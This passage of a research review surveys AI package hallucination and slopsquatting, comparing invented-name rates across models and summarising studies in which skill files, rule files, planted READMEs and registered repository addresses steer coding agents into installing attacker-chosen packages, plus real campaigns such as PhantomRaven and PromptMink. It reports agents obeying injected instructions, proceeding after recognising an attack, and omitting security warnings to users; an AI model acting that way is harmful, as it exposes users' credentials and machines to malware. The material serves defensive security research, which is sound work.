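In the 16-model study, 81% of invented package names came from only one model, even though several of the models belonged to the same families and had presumably been trained on much the same data. Real package names were far more likely to appear in the output of many models.

For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of invented names that both produced by the number that either produced. The average was 0.22. The highest, 0.34, was between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 names out of 1,005. Even two models from the same company, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 0.18, so the names one model invents poorly predict the names another will invent.

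Invented package names that all five models share recur much more often than the rest. Churilov found 2,282 distinct invented names, 104 of which came from all five models. Those 104 make up less than 5% of the distinct names but account for 42% of the 6,363 total mentions. The other 2,178 names appeared less than twice each on average. An attacker could therefore cover a large share of what these models invent by registering a small number of packages, if the registries allowed it.

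The registries do not let outsiders register all of the invented names. Four names in Ember's closed scope account for 148 of the 209 mentions of shared JavaScript names. For Python, PyPI's security team told Churilov how many names on his earlier, longer list an outsider could register, but not which ones, so the proportion of the current Python names that an attacker could use is unknown.

### What causes invented names

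Spracklen and colleagues describe the precise causes as an open question. They tested several explanations and found that randomness, the most obvious one, is only part of the cause. If models invented names only through unlucky random choices, settings that reduce randomness should prevent it.

The OpenAI models' hallucination rates barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 1. They rose steeply only above 1, reaching 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4 at the maximum of 2. The researchers then tried ten settings that stop a model from choosing unlikely words, and the rate rose slightly, by an average of 1.16%. Djire and colleagues had models always choose the most likely next piece of text. The average mention rate was still 25.6%, compared with 29.7% under ordinary settings, so in many cases the invented name is the model's most likely output.

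Lack of knowledge explains some cases. All 16 models invented Python package names more often for questions and packages that had become popular in 2023 than for older ones, which is consistent with guessing when a subject is new to them. The paper gives the average difference as 10% without specifying whether this means percentage points, and one of its sentences states the opposite result. Recent packages may also be more specialised, which could raise the rate even if the model had seen them in training.

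Models also invent package names that they can often recognise as false. When asked "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" about names from their own output, three of the four models tested (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and one of the DeepSeek models) answered correctly more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid.

Two other explanations account for few of the invented Python names. Packages that PyPI has removed are a negligible source. Confusion with JavaScript may explain more, but under a tenth of the invented names match packages on npm, and some of those matches must be coincidences because npm has millions of names. The eight other registries the researchers checked matched less than 1% of the invented names combined.

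Larger models often have lower rates of invented names, but not always. Djire and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model in each of three families, and the larger one's mention rate was 18 to 20 points lower. In the 2024 study, the smallest DeepSeek model did better than the largest in Python, at 13.6% against 16.5%, but much worse in JavaScript. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a lower rate than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Churilov had attributed this partly to Haiku's use of extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, but withdrew the explanation when he found that his program had never switched it on.

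Nobody has properly tested why different models invent the same name. Churilov suggests two causes, shared training text and over-applied naming conventions, and both fit his results. The Ember names are the clearest case for conventions. The overlap between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini could come from common training data or from similar naming tendencies, and he says he cannot tell which. Telling them apart would require searching the training data for the invented names or training models with and without the relevant texts.

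He suggests that Python's rates are higher because its package names follow many different patterns, which gives a model more ways to produce a plausible false one. This explanation is also untested. If the names alone were responsible, most models should do worse in Python, but only three of the eight small models that Djire and colleagues tested did. Four did worse in JavaScript, and one had the same rate in both.

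### From single questions to agents

The 2026 rates come from one response to each question, with no conversation before or after it. Churilov collected the responses between 22 and 28 April 2026 from models released no later than March 2026, so the rates may not hold for newer models. The identity of one model is slightly uncertain because he requested DeepSeek V3.2 through a general name that the company can point at any version, and some replies from the same period identified the model as deepseek-v4-flash.

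He also reused the older study's questions, which have been public since January 2025, and did not write any new ones. If the new models saw those questions in training, their hallucination rates may be lower than they would be on new questions.

The refusals also leave unknown how many names GPT-5.4-mini would have invented for the questions it did not answer. Some of them may be replies of "None", which the 2024 study told models to give when a question needed no code. If Churilov kept that instruction, those replies would count as refusals. He also ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money and did not test whether more reasoning would change how often it invented names.

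The models also had no tools, so they could not search a registry, read a project's lockfile or try an install command and see it fail. If 3% of responses name an invented package, an agent may install one in more or less than 3% of its tasks. The rate could be lower because many tasks need no new package and an agent can check a name before using it, or higher because a long task may require the agent to choose packages several times.

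Spracklen and colleagues gave a model code it had written and asked which packages to install, to imitate a user whose program has just stopped because a package is missing. This step is the closest in these studies to a coding agent's situation. An agent faces a similar decision after a missing-module error, but it can run the install command immediately.

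## Experiments with coding agents that install packages

Researchers have tested whether searching the web, reading error messages and testing programs keeps coding agents from installing the wrong package. In many of these experiments, the researchers put a wrong package name in the project's files or gave the agent instructions that pushed it towards one, so the results do not measure how often an agent makes this mistake on its own.

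The rate of unprompted errors measures the risk to someone who makes an ordinary request in a clean project. Induced errors occur after an attacker gets text in front of the agent, which takes more work than registering a package name and waiting for an agent to install it. The induced rates are much higher, but they don't measure how often agents install invented packages in normal use.

### Live checks on difficult tasks

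In 2025, the security company Trend Micro compared plain models with coding agents. Park's *Slopsquatting* begins with a case much like the export script. Park asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web at length before answering, to generate a simple web application. The application stopped with an error, and ChatGPT recommended installing starlette-reverse-proxy to fix it. The install failed because PyPI had no such package.

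For the main test, a model wrote 100 web-development tasks, each combining at least four advanced areas and calling for the latest Python libraries. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved them, and a separate step listed the packages that each solution imported. Most solutions contained no invented package names, but some tasks produced two to four, usually when they called for several new libraries. Park then ran the ten worst tasks by hand in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the code editor Cursor. He gave Cursor three add-ons, which supplied current documentation, split problems into steps and searched the web.

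The coding agents roughly halved the rate of invented names, and Cursor with its add-ons did better still. None of them eliminated invented names.

Some of this improvement may not be due to the agents. Tasks chosen because they gave unusually bad results tend to give better ones the next time, regardless of which system attempts them. Rerunning the plain models on the same ten tasks would show how much of the improvement came from the agents.

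Some of the wrong names may also have come from the tasks. A chart of the task topics includes "WaveSocket (Latest)", and Park later uses wave and socket as an example of how agents join familiar words into false names. If a task asked for WaveSocket, the task induced the error. The count also has the import-name problem, since one of the examples of a hallucinated name, opentelemetry, is the correct import name for a real package called opentelemetry-api.

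Park describes Cursor's setup as checking each package against a live index, but none of the three add-ons was a PyPI lookup. This may explain why Cursor sometimes used package names from other registries, such as serverless-python-requirements, an npm plugin. A web search can confirm that a name exists without showing which registry it belongs to.

The test counted package names in the agents' solutions, not the install commands they ran. It is reasonable evidence that agents still invent package names on difficult tasks, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

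### Web search and invented addresses

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment that measured the effect of searching the web, though with repositories rather than packages. They studied requests to "clone" a project, which means downloading a copy of it from GitHub. A GitHub address includes the owner's account name, which users often leave out, so the agent has to look it up or guess. If it guesses an account that does not exist, an attacker can register that account and put a malicious project at the address.

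This attack, called HalluSquatting, concerns the addresses of repositories and of skills, which are stored instructions that an agent can download and follow. Press reports often describe it instead as an attack on packages.

The user makes a normal request and nobody has tampered with the agent, but it still gives the wrong address. Without tools, six models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of their answers about ten popular projects created in 2025, compared with 0.9% for five famous older projects. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the account named as the owner did not exist, so an attacker could have registered it.

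These rates do not apply to packages. A project's name does not show who owns it, so a model that has never seen the project's address has to guess the owner. Most package names do not include an owner, and a model can often recall or work out the right name.

The effect of searching is more likely to apply to packages too. Spira and colleagues sent 1,500 requests to Cursor's command-line agent, using three models and up to nine ways of wording the request, and got 1,381 usable addresses. When the agent searched the web first, 877 of 939 addresses were correct (93.4%), compared with 4 of 442 (0.9%) when it did not. The agent chose when to search, so this was not a randomised comparison. But two of the three models had also been wrong most of the time without tools, so searching probably made the difference.

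A search tool helps only if the agent uses it. In Cursor's agent, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and never gave a wrong address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of runs and gave a wrong address 71.5% of the time. Google's Gemini CLI searched in about 15% of runs, and 82% of the addresses it gave were wrong.

The wording of the request also affected whether the agents searched, and the effect differed between models. When asked to clone a project called librepods, Sonnet never searched, while Gemini 3 Flash searched in 95% of runs. When asked to print the command for cloning it, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs and Gemini in 10%. Users have no practical way of knowing which wording will make an agent search.

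To test the whole attack, the researchers registered the address that models most often invented for librepods and briefly put instructions for the agent there. They tried six coding assistants, some in more than one configuration, with 20 attempts each. The assistants downloaded the fake project in 35–100% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 20–65% of attempts. The researchers also tested invented skill addresses on three general-purpose AI assistants, with ten attempts each, and the attack succeeded in 40–100% of attempts.

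Downloading a repository does not run its code, so this attack, unlike one that uses a malicious package, works only if the agent also follows the instructions in the repository.

### Installs of invented package names

Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about packages in *Harmless Yet Harmful*. They gave each agent a skill file to guide it on every task and counted the install commands that the agents actually ran. A skill file is a type of instruction file, a stored text that an agent reads as standing guidance. Rule files, which often set out how to work on a particular project, are another type. Programmers often download instruction files from public collections instead of writing their own.

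The table shows the share of runs in which an agent executed an install command for an invented package name. OpenCode and OpenHands are open-source harnesses.

| Harness | Ordinary skill file | File rewritten to encourage speculation | Subtler rewritten file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.33% | 90.77% | 38.06% |
| OpenCode | 1.05% | 60.34% | 27.99% |
| OpenHands | 1.11% | 82.29% | 42.52% |

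Only the results for the ordinary file, which came from a public marketplace, measure how often agents make this error unprompted. They suggest that an agent that can run commands and read error messages still tries to install an invented package in about 1–3% of runs. This is close to the share of single answers in which the models in Churilov's study invented a name, but the models and tasks were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

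Hsu and colleagues also do not name the model that produced these figures in their results for the three harnesses. The paper's stated default is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. If they used it here, the Claude Code row describes Anthropic's harness running an older Alibaba model, not one of Anthropic's Claude models. Current models might do better or worse.

The ordinary rates may also be based on very few installs. A single install could account for each of the two lower figures, since one run in 95 is 1.05% and one in 90 is 1.11%.

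Hsu and colleagues also measured how often agents generated an invented name and how often they proposed installing one, but they used separate tasks for each measure. This is why OpenCode, with the ordinary file, proposed such an install in none of its runs but executed one in 1.05%, which would be impossible if the tasks were the same. The figures therefore cannot be used to calculate what proportion of invented names end in an install command.

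The researchers did not register any of the names, so these attempts would normally have failed. Attempts are the right measure for slopsquatting, but they do not show whether the agents recovered sensibly after the error.

In a small control test, Bagmar and Saraf gave agents a project that imported Celery, a popular tool for running background jobs, and left the package's name out of the documentation. All seven models worked out the correct name in every run. Celery is an easy case, however, because it is well known and its import name and package name are the same. A harder test would use obscure packages, or ones with two different names, such as opencv-python, which is imported as cv2.

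### Skill files that encourage speculation

When Hsu and colleagues rewrote the skill file to encourage speculation, agents tried to install an invented package in 60–91% of runs. The file did not name any package, so the models made up the names themselves, but the researchers had induced them to do it. An attacker could publish a file like this, see which names it leads models to invent, and register those names.

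Not all tampering with the file has this effect. When the researchers used an older technique that relies on confusing wording to make models hallucinate, agents tried to install an invented package in only 2–3% of runs, about the same as with the ordinary file.

A programmer also has to accept the file. Ten computer science students reviewed the files without knowing which was which, and only half would have used the one that encouraged speculation most strongly. All ten would have used the subtler version, which still led to install attempts in 28–43% of runs. Ten students are too few to show how experienced developers would react, but the results suggest an attacker has to give up some effectiveness to avoid suspicion.

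Newer models can also be vulnerable. In tests without a harness, a file written for the Qwen model raised the share of GPT-5's responses containing an invented package name from 1.28% to 29.29%. Rewriting the file also made the default model repeat invented names more often, as distinct names fell from 73.7% to 54.4% of all the names it invented. An attacker who registered the same number of packages could then reach more victims.

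Giving the model access to a registry lookup to check that each package existed made almost no difference. The rate of install commands for invented names was 51.12% with the check and 50.63% without it. The check evidently did not block missing packages, since that would have brought the rate to zero. The rate did fall to zero when the researchers restricted the model to a fixed list of approved packages.

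### Instruction files that push a chosen package

An attacker who controls an instruction file can use it to direct the agent to a package the attacker has already registered, so the attack does not require the model to invent a package name.

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) call this Dependency Steering in *Trust Me, Import This*. They tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, mainly on tasks that would normally use requests, a popular Python package for connecting to websites. With skill files designed for the attack, 21–100% of responses included a made-up alternative in their code, install commands or dependency files, depending on the model and the set of questions.

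With an ordinary skill file, the same models sometimes invented package names on their own. The smallest model, Phi-4-mini, had the highest rate, at 13–32%, while the two largest had rates between zero and 3.7%. The models that made the fewest of these unprompted errors were among the easiest to steer. The largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, used the attacker's package in 62–100% of responses.

These success rates are probably near the upper limit. Liu and colleagues designed the files to succeed, without requiring them to look innocent, and tested them on only a tenth of the relevant tasks. They also did not run any installs, so the results don't show what an agent would have done with the models' output.

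Models sometimes corrected a package name that looked like a typing error. When a skill file openly told Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to use requets, that name appeared in 9.38% of its responses, compared with 87.5% for a longer name that did not look like a misspelling. A file designed for the attack easily defeated this protection, and the misspelled name appeared every time.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack, PackHallu, on agents that could install the package. The researchers made harmless look-alikes of ten real packages, such as numpy_hl for the mathematics library numpy, and put them on a private copy of PyPI. The name came from the rule file and the package existed, so this is not package hallucination, despite the paper's title.

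Wang and colleagues counted how often the agent's code imported the look-alike package and how often the code also ran successfully and used it. With five models in OpenHands, the averages were 79.29% and 67.68% on short programming tasks. They fell to 18.60% and 16.28% on 43 tasks that involved changing several files in an existing project. Wang and colleagues think the rates fell because the malicious text makes up a smaller part of what the model reads in a large project. Much professional programming is done in large projects, so the lower rates may be more realistic.

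In the same harness, more capable models were generally easier to steer, probably because they follow instructions more reliably, according to Wang and colleagues. A company that upgrades to a better model may therefore see fewer invented package names but gain no protection from a malicious instruction file.

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the look-alike packages best of the commercial products tested. Its code imported the look-alike in 31–59% of tasks, depending on the package, compared with 69–98% for Cursor when Cursor chose the model. The numpy results may be unreliable, because the paper gives both 81.82% and 24.68% for what appears to be the same model and harness.

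The researchers also read the full logs of 87 numpy tasks in Claude Code, which show what the agent did when an import failed:

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Tried to import the look-alike, got an error and went back to numpy | 33 |
| Used the look-alike, so the attack succeeded | 27 |
| Treated the instruction as suspicious and refused | 16 |
| Used numpy without comment | 11 |

More attacks failed because of an import error than because the agent became suspicious. After the error, the agent went back to a package it knew instead of installing the look-alike, which was available on the private registry. In three of the 27 successful attacks, the agent identified the instruction as an attack in its reasoning but still used the package.

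Errors may help less when the model has invented a package name itself. In the numpy tasks, the agent had an obvious, familiar alternative. An agent that invents a name for an unfamiliar job may have no real package to fall back on, and may respond to a failed import by running the install command.

In all three studies of instruction files, scanners designed to find malicious files missed many attacks, and some also flagged harmless files.

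### Wrong names planted in project documents

An attacker can also change the project's ordinary documentation instead of the agent's instruction files. Bagmar and Saraf built twelve test scenarios, each with a trap in a document such as a README or requirements file. They asked agents to install the project's dependencies and check that the project worked, without mentioning security. None of the harnesses automatically checked package names or sources. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided it or warned about it before installing anything.

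The table shows how often each of the nine combinations of harness and model caught five of the attacks. Copilot CLI is GitHub's command-line agent.

| Harness and model | Obvious misspelling | Plausible variant | Untrusted registry on the same machine | Untrusted registry on the internet | Registry hidden in requirements file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
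| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 29/30 | 19/30 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 3/10 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 30/30 | 23/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 1/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 30/30 | 25/30 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 30/30 | 29/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 30/30 | 29/30 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 6/10 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30/30 | 30/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 |
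| Cursor, automatic choice | 29/30 | 2/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

Agents caught obvious misspellings, such as tranformers for transformers, in 268 of 270 runs, but they installed plausible variants, such as azurecore for azure-core, in 53 of 270 runs. Cursor accounted for 28 of those 53 runs. When the document gave a persuasive reason for using a misspelled name, agents installed it in 36 of 270 runs.

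More errors did not make agents more likely to catch an attack. Bagmar and Saraf put 377 misspelled names in one requirements file, and four of the nine combinations caught the attack in two or fewer of ten runs.

Plausible variants resemble slopsquatting more closely than the other traps do, since many of the names that several models invent are also one character away from a real name. But a planted name tests whether an agent notices someone else's mistake. When an agent invents a name such as azurecore, it has already judged that name a likely answer, and the name doesn't come from a suspicious document. Models can often recognise their own false names when asked, but nobody asks during an ordinary task. The detection rates for planted names may therefore overstate how often agents would catch names they invent themselves.

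An unregistered package name can make an agent look safer than it is. In a test with Rust, another programming language, three models all avoided a misspelled package, but Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so only because nobody had registered the name and the build failed. In a similar test on npm, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 installed a misspelled package without a warning, while Opus 4.8 caught it every time.

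Agents did much worse when the problem was the package's source. In most combinations, they usually installed packages from an untrusted registry if the project's documents included instructions to do so. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models learn about misspelled packages from published security warnings, whereas instructions to add another registry are routine in companies. This weakness matters less for slopsquatting, because the attacker's package is on PyPI or npm, where the agent would normally look.

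In one test, the program's misleading error message included an instruction to install data-utils, a real but unrelated package. No agent installed it in any combination. However, the project already contained the module it needed, and its documentation did not mention data-utils, so the agents had good clues that the instruction was wrong. The test does not cover ordinary missing-module errors, which include no such instruction.

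### The same model in a different harness

Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted registry on the same machine in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only one of ten in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf then ran the Copilot test another 30 times with an identical copy of the project, and Opus caught the attack in nine of those runs. The model and the files were the same, so the difference must come from the harness or from chance. A difference this large would occur by chance in only about one in 10,000 experiments.

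Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the untrusted registry on the internet in all ten Copilot runs but in none of the ten Claude Code runs, so Claude Code was not safer in general.

Bagmar and Saraf think Claude Code did better with Opus because it pauses before running a command, which gives the model a chance to act on warning signs. They attribute Copilot's advantage with Sonnet to security guidance in its system prompt, the standing instructions a harness gives the model. The experiment does not test either explanation, because changing the harness changes the instructions, tools and approval process together. The pause is not enough by itself, since Sonnet and Haiku mostly missed the registry on the same machine in Claude Code too. Switching the pause on and off within one harness would be a better test of its effect.

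The harness also affected how often Sonnet caught wrong package names. Across the plausible variants and the misspellings with a persuasive explanation, it caught 37 of 60 in Claude Code and 55 of 60 in Copilot CLI. In Claude Code, it ran the install command from the README, while in Copilot CLI it first rewrote the project's list of dependencies, which may have given it a chance to correct the name.

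Wang and colleagues found similar differences with malicious rule files. Agents running the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, imported the look-alike of pandas, a data-analysis package, in 50% of tasks in the Aider harness and 98.72% in the OpenHands harness. A company therefore cannot assume that a model will do as well in one product as it did in another, or that a test result will hold after a harness update.

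### Warnings that come too late

Agents installed a planted wrong package name in 91 of the 1,080 runs that tested individual names. In 68 of those 91 runs, the agent flagged the mistake after running the install command, when a malicious package's code could already have run.

A warning that the agent found and corrected a wrong package can mislead a developer into thinking the problem is over, even though the package could have copied a database password before the agent removed it. The developer would still need to replace every password and key that the package could have read.

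Agents can also fail to tell users about security warnings. When Bagmar and Saraf had agents install 20 npm packages with known security flaws, npm printed a warning after each installation. Opus 4.8 passed the warning on to the user all 20 times, but GPT-5.5 did so only once.

In one test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from an untrusted registry in all ten runs, then identified it as malicious every time a user asked for a security review. Because the package's code had already run by then, Bagmar and Saraf argue for an automatic check before the install command.

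## Evidence from registries, repositories and real attacks

An agent that tries to install an invented package does no harm unless somebody has registered the name. Registries show which names people have registered, and public repositories show where invented names have spread. Researchers have published harmless packages to see who installs them, and security companies have reported several real attacks.

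### Harmless packages under invented names

In early 2024, Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. The AI company Hugging Face does have a command-line tool, but the command to install it is `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the false name as a test. Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that the package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

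Some of those downloads probably came from documentation rather than directly from a model. Alibaba had copied the false install command into the README of one of its public repositories, so anyone who followed the README would have downloaded Lanyado's package. People could also make the mistake on their own, because the false name is an obvious guess.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen describes an invented package name that had spread through skill files. He found it while searching for npx commands that named unpublished packages. The npx command downloads an npm package, if it isn't already on the machine, and runs it immediately. The invented name, react-codeshift, kept coming up on GitHub. It mixes the names of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. When Eriksen registered it with an empty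 package on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories already mentioned it.

Eriksen traced the name to a single commit in October 2025, which added 47 skill files written by a language model to a public project. At least two of the files told agents to run react-codeshift. About 100 of the 237 repositories were copies of the project with the file still in its original place. One user had put it in more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. All the mentions go back to one mistake, so the count shows how widely people copied the file, not how often models invent the name. Eriksen found no major projects among the repositories.

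The new package had about 74 downloads on the first day, and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen says an unused npm package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads from automatic systems on its first day and none after that. He therefore attributes the 12 later downloads to agents following the skill files. This is plausible, but a person who copied the command from a skill file would have produced the same figures.

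In both cases, a model had to invent the name only once. After that, people and agents got it from the README or skill file, including some agents whose models might never have made the error.

### What a download count includes

A download count is the number of times a registry has sent out a package's files, including to mirrors, which keep copies of the registry, and to security companies, which scan new packages. It also counts repeated downloads by the same machine. A build server that installed huggingface-cli 100 times a day would account for about 9,000 of the package's 30,000 downloads. Durnas calls the 30,000 downloads authentic but does not explain how Lanyado excluded automatic ones.

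The count can also be too low. Many companies keep their own copies of packages, so a hundred employees may install a package that the company downloaded only once.

Even a download by a real user does not mean there was a victim, since the package's code may not have run or may have found nothing worth stealing. Downloads through npx are better evidence that code ran, because npx runs the package immediately.

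Downloads can also continue after a registry has dealt with a malicious package. In early February 2026, the malicious npm package unused-imports was still getting 233 downloads a week. Durnas suggests that these came from AI recommendations, projects that already depended on the package, or old documentation. npm has since put the package under a security hold, replacing its files with a harmless placeholder. Any later downloads therefore do not harm anyone new, though they show that people or programs still request the package by name.

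### How often somebody registers an invented name

Lanyado and Eriksen each picked a name that was already in circulation. For a more representative figure, Churilov checked all 2,282 names that the five models in his study had invented in April 2026. By 7 November, somebody had registered 25 of them (1.1%). The share was 1.3% on PyPI (22 of 1,746) and 0.6% on npm (3 of 536).

At least one of the 25 packages was malicious, and npm removed it. Two others were harmless. One was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a name reservation, and the other contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22, so the number of malicious packages could be anywhere from 1 to 23. Researchers and defenders also register invented names, and a developer may have chosen an obvious name for a genuine project.

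Churilov also tested whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. His list of the 104 names that all five models invented became public by mistake on 30 April 2026 and stayed online for six months, which let him compare those names with similar ones that had remained private.

The comparison group was the 128 names that exactly four of the five models had invented. Models also often produce these names, so an attacker should have found them about as attractive. To make the comparison fairer, he grouped the names by length and by how often the models had produced them, and used only groups that contained both published and private names. That left 87 published names and 101 private ones. He fixed this plan before he checked the registries.

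People had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 private ones, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5). Churilov therefore detected no effect of publication, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate one. If people normally register 1% of such names, publication would have had to raise the share to about 10.5% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The interval also includes an increase of 2.5 points, which would more than triple a 1% rate.

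There are two other reasons to be cautious. Few people may have seen the list, since its public archive had only 20 downloads. The registries also would not let outsiders register many of the published names. If the private names were easier to register, the comparison would have understated the effect of publication.

Someone did register one name after it became public. That package contained no code, and its name was among the 13 that Churilov had printed in earlier versions of his paper. Nobody registered any of the other 91 public names, which were only in the list. One registration is too few to show that printing a name in a paper is riskier than only including it in the list.

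The models also suggested at least 23 names that had already been used for malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting. The 13 npm names are less convincing examples, because npm had already replaced those packages with its own placeholders. The ten PyPI packages are gone, so someone might be able to reuse their names unless PyPI has blocked them. The original attackers may not have been exploiting hallucinations, because typosquatters also choose names that resemble real packages, and models invent many names of that kind.

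### PhantomRaven and unused-imports

The package unused-imports was part of PhantomRaven, a group of 126 npm packages that Koi Security discovered in October 2025. The packages had been appearing since August and had more than 86,000 downloads in total. Automatic downloads would account for about 8,000 to 13,000 of these if each package had the 60 to 100 that Eriksen considers normal, and new versions of a package would probably attract more.

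The packages' own code only printed "Hello, world!", but each package listed a dependency by web address instead of by version number. When somebody installed the package, npm downloaded that dependency from a server outside the registry and ran its preinstall script.

Koi says the names of the PhantomRaven packages exploited hallucinations. For example, a model might well shorten eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a real tool for tidying JavaScript code, to unused-imports, which was one of the PhantomRaven names. Koi also says it found projects that depended on PhantomRaven packages because their developers had followed AI recommendations. But it published no model answers containing the names and no evidence of how those developers came to install the packages.

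The names have other possible explanations. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) adds 83 packages to the list and describes them as imitations of brands such as Adobe and Airbnb. One of the packages had a version numbered 99.0.0, a typical sign of dependency confusion. Programmers write unused-imports without its prefix in the settings of ESLint, the program that uses the plugin, so the attacker could have found the short name there. Another package was called some-other-config-you-use, which looks like a placeholder from somebody's instructions. Models may have invented some of the names, but nobody has shown that they invented unused-imports or that the attacker chose it for that reason. Durnas says that Aikido cannot prove what the attackers intended.

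Reports also differ on what the packages stole. Koi says they took npm tokens, GitHub credentials and secrets from build systems. But in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, an analysis for Endor Labs, Misal and Raj (2026) concluded that no secrets or credentials appeared to have left the machines. They found that the code collected email addresses, details of the machine and its network, and information about the build system. They also identified 88 more packages from November 2025 to February 2026 and compared their code with that of earlier ones, including unused-imports. Of the code's 259 lines, 257 were identical, and the other two differed only in the address that received the data. Misal and Raj's conclusion therefore probably applies to unused-imports too, although the packages' author controlled the server and could have sent different code to some users.

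The author told Endor Labs that the packages were security research, meant to show companies that they were vulnerable and to provide evidence for bug bounties, which are payments for reporting security flaws. One of the author's usernames, jpdhackerone11, is consistent with this, since HackerOne runs bug-bounty programmes. Misal and Raj softened the language of their article but still objected that the code collected much more than a test would need, that nothing in the packages mentioned research, and that the author kept changing accounts.

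Endor Labs reported on 12 March 2026 that the author had replaced the data-collecting code on one server with a harmless script. But *PhantomRaven Wave 5*, by the security company Mend.io, describes 33 more packages that again collected email addresses and build-system details, the latest from 26 April. Mend.io treats the author as an attacker and regards a comment in the code about "security testing" as an excuse prepared in advance. The packages sent data from people's machines without their consent, whatever the author intended.

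None of these reports shows a coding agent installing a PhantomRaven package.

### PromptMink

The evidence of an agent's involvement is better for PromptMink, a campaign against cryptocurrency developers. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, found 60 of the campaign's packages over seven months.

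The attackers used two kinds of package. Bait packages, such as @solana-launchpad/sdk, did something useful for cryptocurrency programs and contained no malicious code, but they depended on packages that stole data, such as @validate-sdk/v2. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and changed the bait to use the new package, so the bait could keep building a reputation.

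On 28 February 2026, a commit added the malicious dependency to openpaw-graveyard, an automated cryptocurrency trading program. The commit named Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. This is good evidence that a coding agent helped add the package to a real project, but it does not show whether the model or a person chose the package or ran the install command.

In PromptMink, the attackers made up the package names themselves and published the packages before anyone chose them, so it was not slopsquatting. The README files praise the packages' performance at length, which is part of why Pezo suggests the attackers wrote them to appeal to coding agents. An attacker can test such text on a model before publishing it. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages, wrote that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed. The attackers targeted people too. Rizzo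 reports in *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network* that the wider campaign also used social media and GitHub repositories to promote its packages. Rizzo found more than 50 malicious packages in over 100 repositories, but some of those repositories may have belonged to the attackers.

The malware first collected .env and .json files from the project's folder. Later versions searched more of the machine, copied whole projects and added the attackers' SSH key so that they could log in. Pezo says this gave them access to cryptocurrency wallets and funds, but does not report how much money they took. Developers often keep database passwords in .env files. The same malware could therefore have found the password for a customer database if it had run in a company's project, but Pezo does not report a case of this.

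### Unclaimed names in llms.txt files

The clearest evidence that agents install unclaimed packages inside companies comes from a test that researchers at an Israeli startup ran with harmless packages. Schneier (2026) quotes a press report of the test in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. The researchers looked for false package names in llms.txt files, which summarize a website for AI systems and link to its important pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files and attributes two thirds of them to a plugin, so some website owners may never have read theirs.

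The startup's researchers scanned 6,214 websites of defence contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies. They found 8,265 llms.txt files and longer versions of them. On 120 of the sites, a file pointed to a package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these names and published packages that contacted their server when they ran.

The first response came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour. A few dozen more followed from other Fortune 500 companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. These records are much stronger evidence than the react-codeshift download figures because they identify the agents. The press report does not give the number of installs each agent made or indicate whether a person approved them.

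It is also unclear whether models invented any of the names. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists hallucinated documentation as one possible cause, along with human error, copying mistakes, and renamed or abandoned packages. An attacker can register a false name whether a person or a model wrote it. But because the cause is unclear, these installs cannot be counted as cases of package hallucination.

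### No confirmed theft of a customer database

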